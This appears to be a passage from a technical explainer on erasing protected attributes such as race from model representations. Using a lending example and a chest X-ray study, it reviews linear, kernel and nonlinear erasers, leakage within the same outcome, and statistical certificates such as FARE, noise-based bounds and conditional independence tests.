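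### What linear erasure leaves behind

Those neural networks succeeded because groups with equal means can still have different distributions. In the earlier example with the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, where the attribute is present when the two coordinates have the same sign, the group means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and the attribute stays fully recoverable.

*LEACE* suggests that linear erasure may be enough for deep networks, because they seem to encode features in linear subspaces. It proposes applying the eraser to every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. The CelebA results are a reason not to assume that linear erasure is enough, because if a small nonlinear network can recover the label, later layers, which are also nonlinear, may be able to as well.

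#### Leakage through later decisions

Even a linear classifier's choices can reveal an attribute that linear erasure has removed, because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step. Suppose the lender uses the four-point representation to assign each applicant one of four loan products. It scores the products with the weights $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and picks the one with the highest score. Each score has the same average in both groups, but the first and third products go only to people with the attribute.

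Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) prove in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that a classifier's predicted classes can reveal an attribute even after it has been linearly erased from the representations. They tested this on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short online biographies, by linearly erasing gender from BERT's representations and then training classifiers whose predicted classes would reveal it. When the classifiers had four to eight classes, their predictions revealed gender completely. This is a worst case, since training a classifier to predict occupation doesn't specifically reward arranging its classes to reveal gender.

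If the groups are equally large and no linear rule can guess race with more than 52% accuracy, then their approval rates under any linear approve-or-deny rule differ by at most 4 percentage points. But LEACE does not guarantee that 52% limit. In the four-point example, the hand-set linear rule was right 75% of the time even though the group means were equal.

#### Kernel erasers

A natural next step is to expand each representation into more features and erase the attribute from those. A kernel measures the similarity between two representations as the dot product of their expanded features. For two coordinates, a quadratic kernel adds their squares and their product, so a linear eraser applied to the expanded features could remove the attribute from the four-point example.

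Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to erase gender from GloVe word representations. For each kernel, they found the direction in the kernel's expanded features that best predicted gender, removed it, and trained a network to make the matching change to the original representations. Before erasure, classifiers using any of the kernels identified gender with over 99% accuracy.

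After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel and settings predicted the erased attribute correctly 59% of the time. A classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings was right 98% of the time. A neural network with one hidden layer was right 97% of the time, regardless of the kernel used for erasure.

A bias test would not have revealed this failure. A standard measure of how strongly male and female names are associated with science and art fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one.

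### Nonlinear erasers

Newer methods are designed to make the whole distribution of representations the same in each group. If they succeeded completely, no predictor could recover the attribute from the representation alone.

#### LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep the eraser simple but give it a stricter objective. Their method, LEOPARD, projects the representation onto fewer dimensions, using the projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the two groups' distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The version below applies LEACE first because matching the distributions approximately can leave a difference in means.

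The tweets carry a "race" label that actually records whether the author wrote in African American or standard English.

| Data | Dimensions kept | Attribute recovered, before → after | By guessing | Task accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: gender erased, task is occupation | 150 | 99.4% → 55.9% | 53.5% | 80.0% → 65.5% |
| Biographies: gender erased, task is occupation | 50 | 99.4% → 54.1% | 53.5% | 80.0% → 54.1% |
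| Tweets: dialect erased, task is sentiment | 15 | 88.0% → 57.2% | 50.0% | 75.8% → 70.2% |

Going from 150 dimensions to 50 made gender only 1.8 points harder to recover, but cost 11.4 points of accuracy on occupation.

The 54.1% figure also makes the erasure look more complete than it was. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared how often the occupation classifier predicted each of the 28 occupations for men and for women. These differences summed to 0.29, down from 0.57 before erasure. At 0.29, someone who saw only the predicted occupation could guess gender correctly about 57% of the time among equal numbers of men and women. This is hard to see from probe accuracy, partly because always guessing the larger group already scores 53.5%.

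#### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a neural network to erase the attribute. They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and the functions of the attribute that vary with them. With a suitable kernel, the criterion is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent.

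Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. It trains an encoder to reduce the dependence on the attribute while preserving dependence on the original representation and, if available, on the task labels.
2. It picks out functions of the encoder's output that have no covariance with the attribute but follow the task and the original representation closely. These become the input to the next round.

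Obliviator's gradual erasure preserves more of the useful information than a single round would. It changes the representation itself until no dependence remains under the criterion, while the kernel erasers above remove a direction from one fixed set of features.

Akbari and colleagues tried several nonlinear probes and reported the accuracy of the best one. On biographies and two sets of tweets, Obliviator reduced that accuracy to the level of guessing. The best earlier method left it 8 to 12 points above guessing on BERT's original representations, and 12 to 14 points above after they had trained BERT further on the task.

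The choice of probe may explain some of that shortfall. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested KRaM, one of the same earlier methods, on BERT's representations of biographies and recovered gender only 3 points more often than by guessing. Akbari and colleagues found that no earlier method got closer than 8 points to guessing on the same task. Differences in tuning could also be responsible. Either way, an auditor can't attribute a recovery rate to the eraser alone.

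The cost in task accuracy varied widely:

- On the tweets, Obliviator lost very little accuracy when it could use the task labels, and more when it could not.
- On the biographies, the cost was larger with BERT and GPT-2 than with newer models. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and task labels, complete erasure reduced accuracy on occupation only mildly.
- When they changed the mix of tweets so that 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, erasure cost more accuracy.

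Akbari and colleagues attribute the last result to a biased estimate of the dependence. But the association itself also increases error, as the earlier inequality for the two groups' error rates showed.

#### A guarantee under ideal conditions

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report a better trade-off than Obliviator on the biographies, without using task labels. They train an encoder to produce a representation independent of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation plus the attribute. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the independence holds in the whole population, the erased representation contains everything except the attribute.

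Training on a finite sample doesn't ensure either condition. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. This assumption fails in lending because income and repayment both differ by race.

### Leakage among people with the same outcome

He et al. studied what erasure can achieve when the task and the attribute are associated. Their motivating example was a hospital that shares X-ray representations for one authorised diagnosis and wants to reveal nothing else. A lender whose representation has to predict repayment faces the same question.

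Anyone who knows whether an applicant repaid can already make a guess at race. He and colleagues call this imputation. They measure the association by the difference in repayment rates,

$$\beta = P(Y = 1 \mid A = 1) - P(Y = 1 \mid A = 0),$$

and show that the best AUROC from the task label alone, the imputation ceiling, is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}.$$

With the earlier repayment rates of 80% for White and 40% for Black applicants, the ceiling is 0.70, a race probe's score on a perfect forecast of repayment. This is the probability of correctly identifying the Black applicant in a random pair, one from each group, by guessing that the one who defaulted is Black. The guess is right when the Black applicant defaulted and the White applicant repaid, which has a probability of $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. Both repaid or both defaulted with a probability of 0.44, and half of the guesses in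 those cases are right, which adds 0.22 and brings the total to 0.70.

Conditional leakage, defined earlier, is the representation's dependence on race given the task label. Without it, no score computed from the representation can have an AUROC above the ceiling. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but one below it doesn't rule leakage out.

#### Why both kinds of erasure cannot hold

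Suppose a repayment score averages 1 for people who repaid and 0 for people who defaulted, whatever their race, so it has no conditional leakage on average. If the score averages 0.8 for White applicants and 0.4 for Black applicants, it still does not linearly guard race across the whole population.

Global erasure has to close the gap between the average scores of Black applicants (0.4) and White applicants (0.8). One way is to add 0.4 to every Black applicant's score. Both groups then average 0.8, but scores now differ by race among people with the same outcome. Among those who repaid, Black applicants average 1.4 and White applicants 1.0. Among those who defaulted, Black applicants average 0.4 and White applicants 0.

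The proof that this is unavoidable uses one identity. Let $q$ be the share of applicants who repay and $\rho_y$ the share of Black applicants among those with outcome $y$. Let $m_y$ be the mean erased representation for that outcome, and $c_y$ the covariance between the erased representation and race within it. The law of total covariance says that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z, A) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

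Global linear guardedness makes the left side zero. Guardedness within each outcome makes $c_0$ and $c_1$ zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero. Then either race and repayment are unassociated ($\rho_1 = \rho_0$), or the representation has the same mean for people who repaid and people who defaulted ($m_1 = m_0$), so a fitted linear model cannot predict repayment from it.

Nonlinear erasers face the same conflict. Suppose a score is independent of race among people with the same outcome. Then each racial group's scores are a mixture of the same two distributions, one for repayers and one for defaulters, in proportions that differ by race. The mixtures can match only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the score does not predict repayment. So if an eraser makes the representation fully independent of race but keeps some information about repayment, the representation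 must depend on race among people with the same outcome.

Conditional leakage can also occur without any association. Let repayment and race be independent fair coin flips, and let the representation be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The representation alone gives no information about race, but anyone who also knows whether the applicant repaid can determine race exactly.

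#### Who bears the cost

Global erasure also makes the score worse at its task, mostly at ranking White repayers above Black defaulters. In the example, these two groups were originally 1 point apart. After erasure they average 1.0 and 0.4, only 0.6 points apart, so the score more often ranks them in the wrong order. Black repayers and White defaulters are now 1.4 points apart, but such pairs are less common.

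He and colleagues derive a formula for this loss that uses only measurements taken before erasure. On CelebA, its average error was about 0.003 in AUROC. Before erasing anything, a lender could use it to estimate how much performance a linear credit model would lose.

#### The CelebA results

The CelebA experiment covered 85 pairs of labels, with one label in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to erase. The association between the two labels ranged from 0 to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling and high cheekbones. To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues gave an attacker the erased representation and the true task label. They computed the AUROC for the attribute separately for each value of the task label, then averaged the two results.

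After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 across the four encoders, and between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. For CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label reached only 0.579. This rose to 0.619 among the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations, as expected from the identity above.

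#### The chest-tube case

The other experiment is closer to a real release. It used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The authorised task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the X-rays that showed a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. The association is therefore about 0.77, and the imputation ceiling is 0.886.

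He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The erased representations then passed two common audits. A linear probe scored 0.5 on the fitting data, as LEACE guarantees. An attacker who saw only the erased representations of new patients scored 0.804. This is below the ceiling, so the release seems to disclose nothing beyond the diagnosis.

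But among X-rays with the same diagnosis, the attacker scored 0.771 (95% confidence interval 0.744 to 0.797). The overall score didn't reflect this because the association was so strong that most of the comparisons behind it were between people with different diagnoses. Erasure had made the attacker worse at those comparisons, which lowered the overall score below the ceiling.

One earlier method made the leak worse. It subtracts from each image the average difference between images with and without a tube, much like adding 0.4 to every Black applicant's score. The conditional AUROC of a neural-network attacker rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with one encoder, and by up to 0.142 with the other two.

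### Erasing within each outcome

He and colleagues propose a different target, called Task-Conditional LEACE. For the lender, it would use the same formula as LEACE but remove two directions: the difference between racial groups among people who repaid, and the difference among people who defaulted. Fitting it requires race and repayment labels, but applying it to a new applicant requires neither.

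The eraser deliberately leaves in the association that runs through the task. After erasure,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z, A) = (\rho_1 - \rho_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z, Y),$$

which is exactly the covariance with race that follows from predicting repayment. The original score in the example, with averages of 0.8 and 0.4, would pass through unchanged. Nonlinear information about race within each outcome also stays in, since the method, like LEACE, equalises only means.

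The chest X-rays show the effect (all figures are AUROCs for new patients):

| What is predicted | Original | LEACE | Task-Conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among X-rays with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

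The task-conditional eraser preserved much more of the linear classifier's accuracy than LEACE did, with almost the same conditional leakage. An auditor who looked only at the first row would have ranked it as the leakier eraser. In the last row, a neural network could still use the permitted information after LEACE, so LEACE had mostly hidden that information from linear classifiers rather than removed it.

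Neither eraser stopped nonlinear attackers, and He and colleagues do not offer a nonlinear eraser with a conditional target. The medical evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 X-rays that showed a tube but no collapsed lung. On CelebA, the new eraser had an advantage only for strongly associated pairs. Its average advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

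A hospital that has authorised a diagnosis can reasonably leave in what the diagnosis reveals about the protected attribute. A lender needs a further argument for doing the same with repayment labels, because they may reflect past discrimination, and this eraser would preserve the effects of that discrimination as permitted information.

### What an erasure report must state

"Race was erased" could describe any of these outcomes, so a report has to name the class of predictors that can no longer recover race. "No linear probe fitted with a convex loss" is a much weaker claim than "none of the five nonlinear probes tried". The report should describe those nonlinear probes and give the result of the best one. It should include an AUROC as well as the loss because, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, a predictor that puts only slightly more than 50% on each correct answer is right every time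 but can have almost the same log loss as guessing.

The report must also say which data the auditor used to fit the eraser, train the probes and test them. No applicant may appear in more than one of these sets. The report should give the number of applicants for each combination of racial group and outcome, since the smallest of these numbers limits what the auditor can detect.

Third, the auditor should report recovery both across all applicants and within each outcome, because an average can hide a leak within one outcome. The auditor should also give the imputation ceiling for comparison. A lender learns who repaid only for the loans it granted, so the figures within each outcome don't directly measure recovery among the applicants it turned down.

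An adequate statement for the lender might read, with invented figures: "We fitted the eraser to 100,000 past loans. On 20,000 loans to other borrowers, the best of five probes, three of them neural networks, predicted race with an AUROC of 0.58 overall, 0.56 among those who repaid and 0.61 among those who defaulted. Repayment alone predicts race with an AUROC of 0.70." A sixth probe might predict race better. To rule that out, the auditor needs a bound that covers every predictor in a class, including those nobody has trained.

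## What a statistical certificate can guarantee

A single successful probe can show that a model encodes race, but failed probes can't rule this out, however many there are. Suppose a probe guesses the race of 1,000 new applicants, half of them Black and half White. If it is right 60% of the time, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%, so the representation predicts race better than chance. If it is right 50% of the time, the interval runs from about 47% to 53%, but this bounds only that probe's accuracy. A different probe may do better, as on the four-point representation described earlier, where a fitted linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds.

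The auditor can extend the limit to a whole class of probes by choosing the class before seeing the test data. Suppose the auditor samples 10,000 applicants from each group and measures how much more often a probe predicts "Black" for one group than for the other. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, gives this difference a 95% margin of 1.9 percentage points for a single probe. To cover a million probes at once, the auditor divides the 5% chance of error among them, which widens the margin only to 4.2 points. If the largest difference in the sample is 4 points, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no probe in the set separates the groups by more than 8.2 points in the population. The bound doesn't cover probes outside the set, such as a network trained later.

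### The distance that limits every predictor

To cover every possible predictor, the auditor needs a limit on how much the representations themselves differ between groups. Write $P_0$ for the distribution of representations among White applicants and $P_1$ for the distribution among Black applicants. The total variation distance between them is

$$d = \sup_S \, |P_1(S) - P_0(S)|.$$

Here $S$ is any region of the representation space. Each region contains some share of each group, and $d$ is the largest difference between those two shares across all regions. $d$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

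Any yes-or-no rule that uses only the representation amounts to choosing a region where the answer is "yes". If a later classifier approves the applicants in $S$, the gap in approval rates is $|P_1(S) - P_0(S)|$, which cannot exceed $d$. The same argument covers a probe that answers "Black" in $S$. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies in the two groups, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_1(S) + 1 - P_0(S)\big] \le \frac{1 + d}{2},$$

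and the best possible predictor reaches this limit. There is a limit on the AUROC too. At every cutoff, the share of Black applicants above it exceeds the share of White applicants above it by at most $d$, so no score can have an AUROC above $\tfrac{1}{2} + d - \tfrac{1}{2}d^2$. A distance of 0.1 therefore allows a balanced accuracy of 0.55 and an AUROC of at most 0.595.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on $d$ when a probe succeeds. A balanced accuracy of 0.60 means $d$ is at least 0.20, apart from sampling error. A certificate needs an upper bound, which is much harder to get.

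### Why samples alone cannot bound it

*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that, for continuous data, no useful upper bound on the total variation distance between two groups is possible without assumptions about their distributions. Any procedure whose upper bound is correct 95% of the time, whatever the distributions, must return 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the two groups have identical distributions, the representation is a single number and the sample is very large.

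A hypothetical population shows why. It consists of a trillion distinct representations drawn from one distribution, with half labeled Black and half White at random. Anyone with the full list could look up the race for any representation, so $d = 1$. But only about one in 20,000 random samples of 10,000 from this list would contain a repeated representation. The auditor's data would look almost exactly as it would if the groups shared one continuous distribution and $d$ were 0. So a procedure that correctly returns 1 for the list must also return 1 when the groups share one distribution.

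Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a real representation has a finite number of possible values, but too many for this to help much. Hore and Barber note that with $K$ possible values, even telling identical distributions from clearly different ones takes a sample on the order of $K^{2/3}$. A representation made of 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each has $2^{16384}$ possible values.

Probably no real model stores race as a lookup table, and an auditor who assumes that the distributions are smooth can get a bound. But the certificate then depends on an assumption that the auditor cannot fully check from the sample. The alternative is to change the representation so that the assumption is unnecessary.

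### FARE: an encoder with finitely many outputs

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) limits the encoder to $k$ different outputs, called cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same representation, so a later classifier cannot tell them apart. The distance then depends on only $k$ pairs of numbers.

Suppose an encoder has three cells and the groups are distributed like this:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
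|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Black applicants | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With finitely many cells, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.$$

The best predictor outputs "White" in cell 1, "Black" in cell 3, and either one in cell 2. Its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.55$. A classifier that approves only applicants in cell 3 approves 20% of White and 30% of Black applicants, and no classifier, however complex, can produce a larger gap.

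#### The sampling correction

In practice the auditor only has estimates of these shares. Jovanović and colleagues rewrite the best balanced accuracy as an average over cells,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \, \max\!\left(\frac{q_i(0)}{2q(0)},\; \frac{q_i(1)}{2q(1)}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all applicants in cell $i$, $q_i(a)$ is the share of that cell's members who belong to group $a$, and $q(a)$ is the group's share of all applicants. They then bound each ingredient and divide the allowed chance of error among the steps:

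1. Bound the group shares $q(a)$ with an exact binomial confidence interval. The data that trained the encoder will do for this, because the group shares don't depend on the encoder.
2. Bound the makeup of every cell in the same way, on data that played no part in training the encoder. The intervals have to hold for all $k$ cells at once, so each gets a smaller chance of error.
3. Bound the average over cells with Hoeffding's inequality, on a third sample.

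If $S^*$ is the resulting limit on balanced accuracy, the certificate is $2S^* - 1$, which bounds both $d$ and the gap in any later classifier's decisions.

In the three-cell example, suppose each of the three samples has 10,000 applicants, with equal numbers from each group, and the three steps allow errors of 1%, 3% and 1%. If the sample shares equal the true ones, the certificate is about 0.18, although the true distance is 0.10. With a million applicants in each sample, the certificate falls to about 0.11.

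The correction grows quickly with the number of cells. Suppose an encoder has 100 equally common cells and race is unrelated to all of them. With samples of 10,000, each cell holds about 100 people, and the certificate would be around 0.45. An auditor who sees that figure cannot tell whether the encoder leaks race or the samples are too small.

#### Building the cells

The encoder in FARE is a decision tree, and each leaf is a cell. An ordinary tree chooses splits that make the task label as uniform as possible within each leaf. FARE also rewards splits that keep the protected groups mixed. For a leaf in which a share $p$ has some property, define the impurity as $G = 2p(1-p)$, which is 0 if everyone is alike and 0.5 if the leaf is evenly divided. The tree minimises

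$$(1 - \gamma)\, G_{\text{task}} + \gamma\,(0.5 - G_{\text{group}}),$$

so a larger $\gamma$ sacrifices accuracy for leaves that reveal less about the group. The cells are easy to read. In one tree with six leaves, for income data from across the United States, a single cell held everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

#### Measured certificates

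On a dataset of patient records with age as the protected attribute, a small neural network trained on one FARE representation reached 79.3% accuracy. Its decisions differed between age groups by 26.2 percentage points, and the 95% certificate was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to make the gap as large as possible. Some had larger gaps than the original network, but all stayed below 39.1 points.

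That certificate does limit harm, but it is weak evidence about encoding. A distance of 0.391 allows a balanced accuracy of 0.70 and an AUROC of 0.81, which most auditors would call a successful probe. Tighter certificates were possible, but they lowered accuracy. For one medical condition that the encoder had not trained on, a representation with a certificate of 0.12 reached 69.5% accuracy, while a less restricted one with a certificate of 0.55 reached 74.4%.

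On the main tasks, limiting the number of cells reduced accuracy only slightly when fairness was not a concern. Predictions from the best FARE representation were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than predictions from the original data. Certificates were tighter on the nationwide income data than on the California portion, as expected with more people per cell.

### Adding noise instead

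A representation can also stay continuous if the model adds random noise to it. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, show that both approaches satisfy the same condition. They use the chi-squared mutual information between the input and the representation, which measures how much the distribution of representations shifts once the input is known. Their main result is that a finite sample can certify a representation if and only if this quantity is finite for every distribution of inputs. For an encoder with $K$ outputs, it is $K - 1$, whether or not the outputs are equally common. For an encoder that gives every input its own output, it can be infinite, and an auditor may then find no dependence between the representation and the attribute even when the representation determines the attribute exactly.

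Gaussian noise keeps the quantity finite. Let $R$ be the length of the longest representation before noise, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ the number of people sampled from each group. The average error in estimating the distance is then at most

$$2\, e^{R^2 / 2\sigma^2} \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right).$$

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the bound, but the exponential makes the bound grow quickly as $R$ increases relative to $\sigma$. With 10,000 people from each group, the bound is 0.07 if $R$ equals $\sigma$, 0.30 if $R$ is twice $\sigma$, and a useless 3.6 if $R$ is three times $\sigma$. When the length is spread evenly over a layer's 1,024 numbers, a ratio $R/\sigma$ of 2 means that the noise in each number is 16 times the size of the number.

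The formula also bounds only the average error over all the samples an auditor might have drawn. Jovanović and colleagues object to this type of guarantee because it gives no assurance about the sample the auditor actually has.

The experiments support using noise more strongly than the formula does. Gitiaux and Rangwala compared it with adversarial training, which trains an encoder to prevent an auditor network from predicting the attribute. They then trained a new classifier on fresh representations. The table shows the difference between groups that each one detected, where 0 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation.

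| Data | Method | Found by the method's own auditor | Found by the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial spiral shapes | Adversarial, cross-entropy loss | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Artificial spiral shapes | Adversarial, L1 loss | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Artificial spiral shapes | Added noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Images of simple shapes | Adversarial, cross-entropy loss | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Images of simple shapes | Adversarial, L1 loss | 0.06 | 0.39 |
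| Images of simple shapes | Added noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Guarantees are generally weaker when the audited party can shape the representation. The adversarial auditors indicated almost complete independence, although the attribute was still easy to recover. Adding noise narrowed the discrepancy to 0.05 or 0.06, but the new classifier still detected slightly more dependence than the auditor, so the auditor's figure was not a strict upper bound. On the spirals, noise also made the original data much harder to reconstruct.

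#### Blurred distance

Hore and Barber do supply a strict bound for noisy representations. They define the blurred total variation distance as the distance between the groups after adding the same kind of noise to both. The auditor blurs the two samples, computes the distance $\hat d_h$ between them at noise level $h$, and adds a margin. With confidence $1 - \alpha$, the blurred distance in the population is at most

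$$\hat d_h + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)}.$$

This holds for any distributions and any sample size. With 10,000 people from each group and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.017 at any noise level.

The difficulty is now in $\hat d_h$, which depends on how much noise is added. If the noise is small compared with the spacing between sampled representations, the blurred samples barely overlap, and $\hat d_h$ is close to 1 even when the groups are identical. Too much noise makes the distance small even when the groups differ. Suppose a representation is a single number, +1 for every Black applicant and −1 for every White applicant. With noise of standard deviation 8, the blurred distance is only 0.10, so a model that encodes race perfectly would get an excellent certificate.

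The range of noise levels between these extremes is much narrower when the data effectively occupy many dimensions. If a layer's representations each contain 1,024 numbers but all lie close to a flat surface with five dimensions, the problem is about as hard as it would be with five numbers. The bound is valid whatever the effective dimension, so the auditor doesn't need to know it in advance, but the bound is informative only if the effective dimension is low.

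A bound on the blurred distance covers only predictors that receive the blurred representation. The distance before blurring is at least as large and may be much larger. The certificate therefore covers the deployed model only if the lender adds the noise to the representation every time the model assesses an applicant.

### Choosing the threshold in advance

FARE computes whatever certificate the data allow, and the user cannot ask for a particular value. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gap a user wanted to guarantee. In the paper's own method, FRG, the user chooses both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level.

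FRG trains a representation on one part of the data, together with an adversary trained to make decisions that differ between groups as much as possible. It then measures the adversary's gap on the held-out part and computes an upper confidence limit for that gap. If the limit is below the user's threshold, FRG releases the representation. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't test a second candidate on the same held-out data, because with enough attempts one would pass by chance.

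On three datasets, with a required confidence of 90%, FRG kept the gap below the threshold in at least 90% of runs. On census data, this held for thresholds as low as 4 percentage points. FRG also tended to preserve more accuracy than FARE.

FRG's proof assumes the best possible adversary, an assumption FARE doesn't need, but FRG approximates that adversary with a trained network. If the network misses a pattern, the confidence limit applies to the gap the network found and not to the largest possible gap, which is the same problem as with the failed probe. The experiments offer only limited reassurance because they also used trained classifiers to measure the gaps. FRG's smaller figures and FARE's larger ones therefore describe different guarantees.

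### Could a sparse code serve as the encoder?

FARE's method of certification is hard to apply to the code a sparse autoencoder produces, because that code has too many possible values. The activations are continuous, and even if the auditor records only which latents are active, 16,000 latents with 50 active at a time allow more than $10^{145}$ patterns. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) notes that, without structural assumptions, the number of samples needed for tests on lists of yes-or-no values grows exponentially with the length of the list.

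The auditor would have to keep only a few latents, because even ten, each on or off, give 1,024 cells. If those cells were equally common and unrelated to race, FARE's procedure would need roughly 2.5 million applicants in its second sample to bring the certificate down to 0.1. A large lender might have that many records. Real latents are usually off, so some patterns would be rare, and merging the rare patterns would reduce the number of applicants needed.

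A certificate for this code would cover the lender's decisions only if the lender computed them from the code alone. Ordinarily, the model's later layers still receive the original representation, not just the autoencoder's code. That representation includes the other latents, the exact activations and the reconstruction error, and any of these could encode race. Suppose the ten latents have a distance of 0.02 but the reconstruction error contains an exact copy of race. The certificate would be correct, but the model could still base every decision on race.

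The lender would therefore have to deploy a new model whose input is ten yes-or-no answers per applicant. That might be acceptable for a simple credit product, but it would discard most of what the original network had learned.

Coarser codes are easier to certify, and the coarsest useful one has two cells, "approve" and "deny". The total variation distance between the two groups is then the gap in their approval rates. With 10,000 applicants from each group, the auditor can estimate this gap to within about 2 percentage points, but the estimate describes only outcomes and doesn't show what the layers encode.

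#### A certificate of something else

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) present what they call a certification framework for autoencoders. They ask whether an autoencoder's reconstruction preserves enough of a language model's behaviour to support a bound on the model's average prediction loss. A lender could easily mistake this framework for a guarantee about protected attributes.

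They first collect the latents that appear on a calibration sample. They then replace the activations at one layer with a reconstruction that uses only those latents. Apart from sampling margins, the bound on the original model's loss has three terms:

- the loss of the model with the reconstruction in place;
- the average change in loss that reconstruction causes;
- a penalty for how often new text calls for latents outside the collected set.

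The bound was lower than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama, later layers were easier to certify than early ones, partly because their reconstruction errors had less effect on the output. An ordinary held-out test would bound the original model's loss more tightly, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bound it indirectly because a direct test would provide no information about the autoencoder.

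None of the three terms involves race. A reconstruction that keeps all the information about race and one that loses it could have almost the same average loss, particularly if race accounts for as little of the representation as it did in the mortgage study. A good faithfulness certificate therefore doesn't show that a search through the latents would have found race, let alone that race is absent.

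### Certificates that hold something else fixed

A lender may concede that its representation predicts race but argue that it contains no information about race beyond what income already gives. In statistical terms, the claim is that the representation and race are independent given income. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that if income is continuous, no test can check this without further assumptions. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the claim is true, then when the claim is false, it will detect the dependence at most 5% of the time, however strong the dependence and however large the sample.

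This is worse than the earlier impossibility result, where the auditor could at least prove that the model encodes race. If the audit holds a continuous variable such as income fixed, the auditor can't prove even that without making assumptions.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a short proof that uses another long list. Suppose a model does encode race beyond income. Draw a trillion applicants from its population, each with a slightly different income. Within this list, income identifies the applicant, and so determines both race and the representation. The lender's claim is therefore true of the list, because race adds no information about the representation once income is known. A valid test may raise an alarm on at most 5% of samples from the list. Those samples look just like samples from the original population, so the test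 can hardly raise an alarm more often there.

In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025), He, Pogodin and colleagues describe a similar case in which two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two appear strongly related, and nobody would think to check that digit. They doubt that such contrived examples explain why conditional independence tests fail so often on real data. For a popular family of these tests, they trace false alarms to errors in estimating how each variable depends on the one held fixed. If the lender's auditor models the effect of income slightly wrong, some of that effect remains in both race and the representation, which can make the representation appear to encode race beyond what income explains.

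#### The escape for discrete labels

Repayment has only two values, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The auditor can choose any measure of how well the representation predicts race and compute it on the original data. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the race labels among the people who repaid and, separately, among those who defaulted, recomputing the measure each time. Shuffling destroys any link between race and the representation within each outcome but leaves everything else unchanged. If the original value is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled values, the auditor can report conditional leakage. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for any measure and any distribution, although a poorly chosen measure may miss real leakage.

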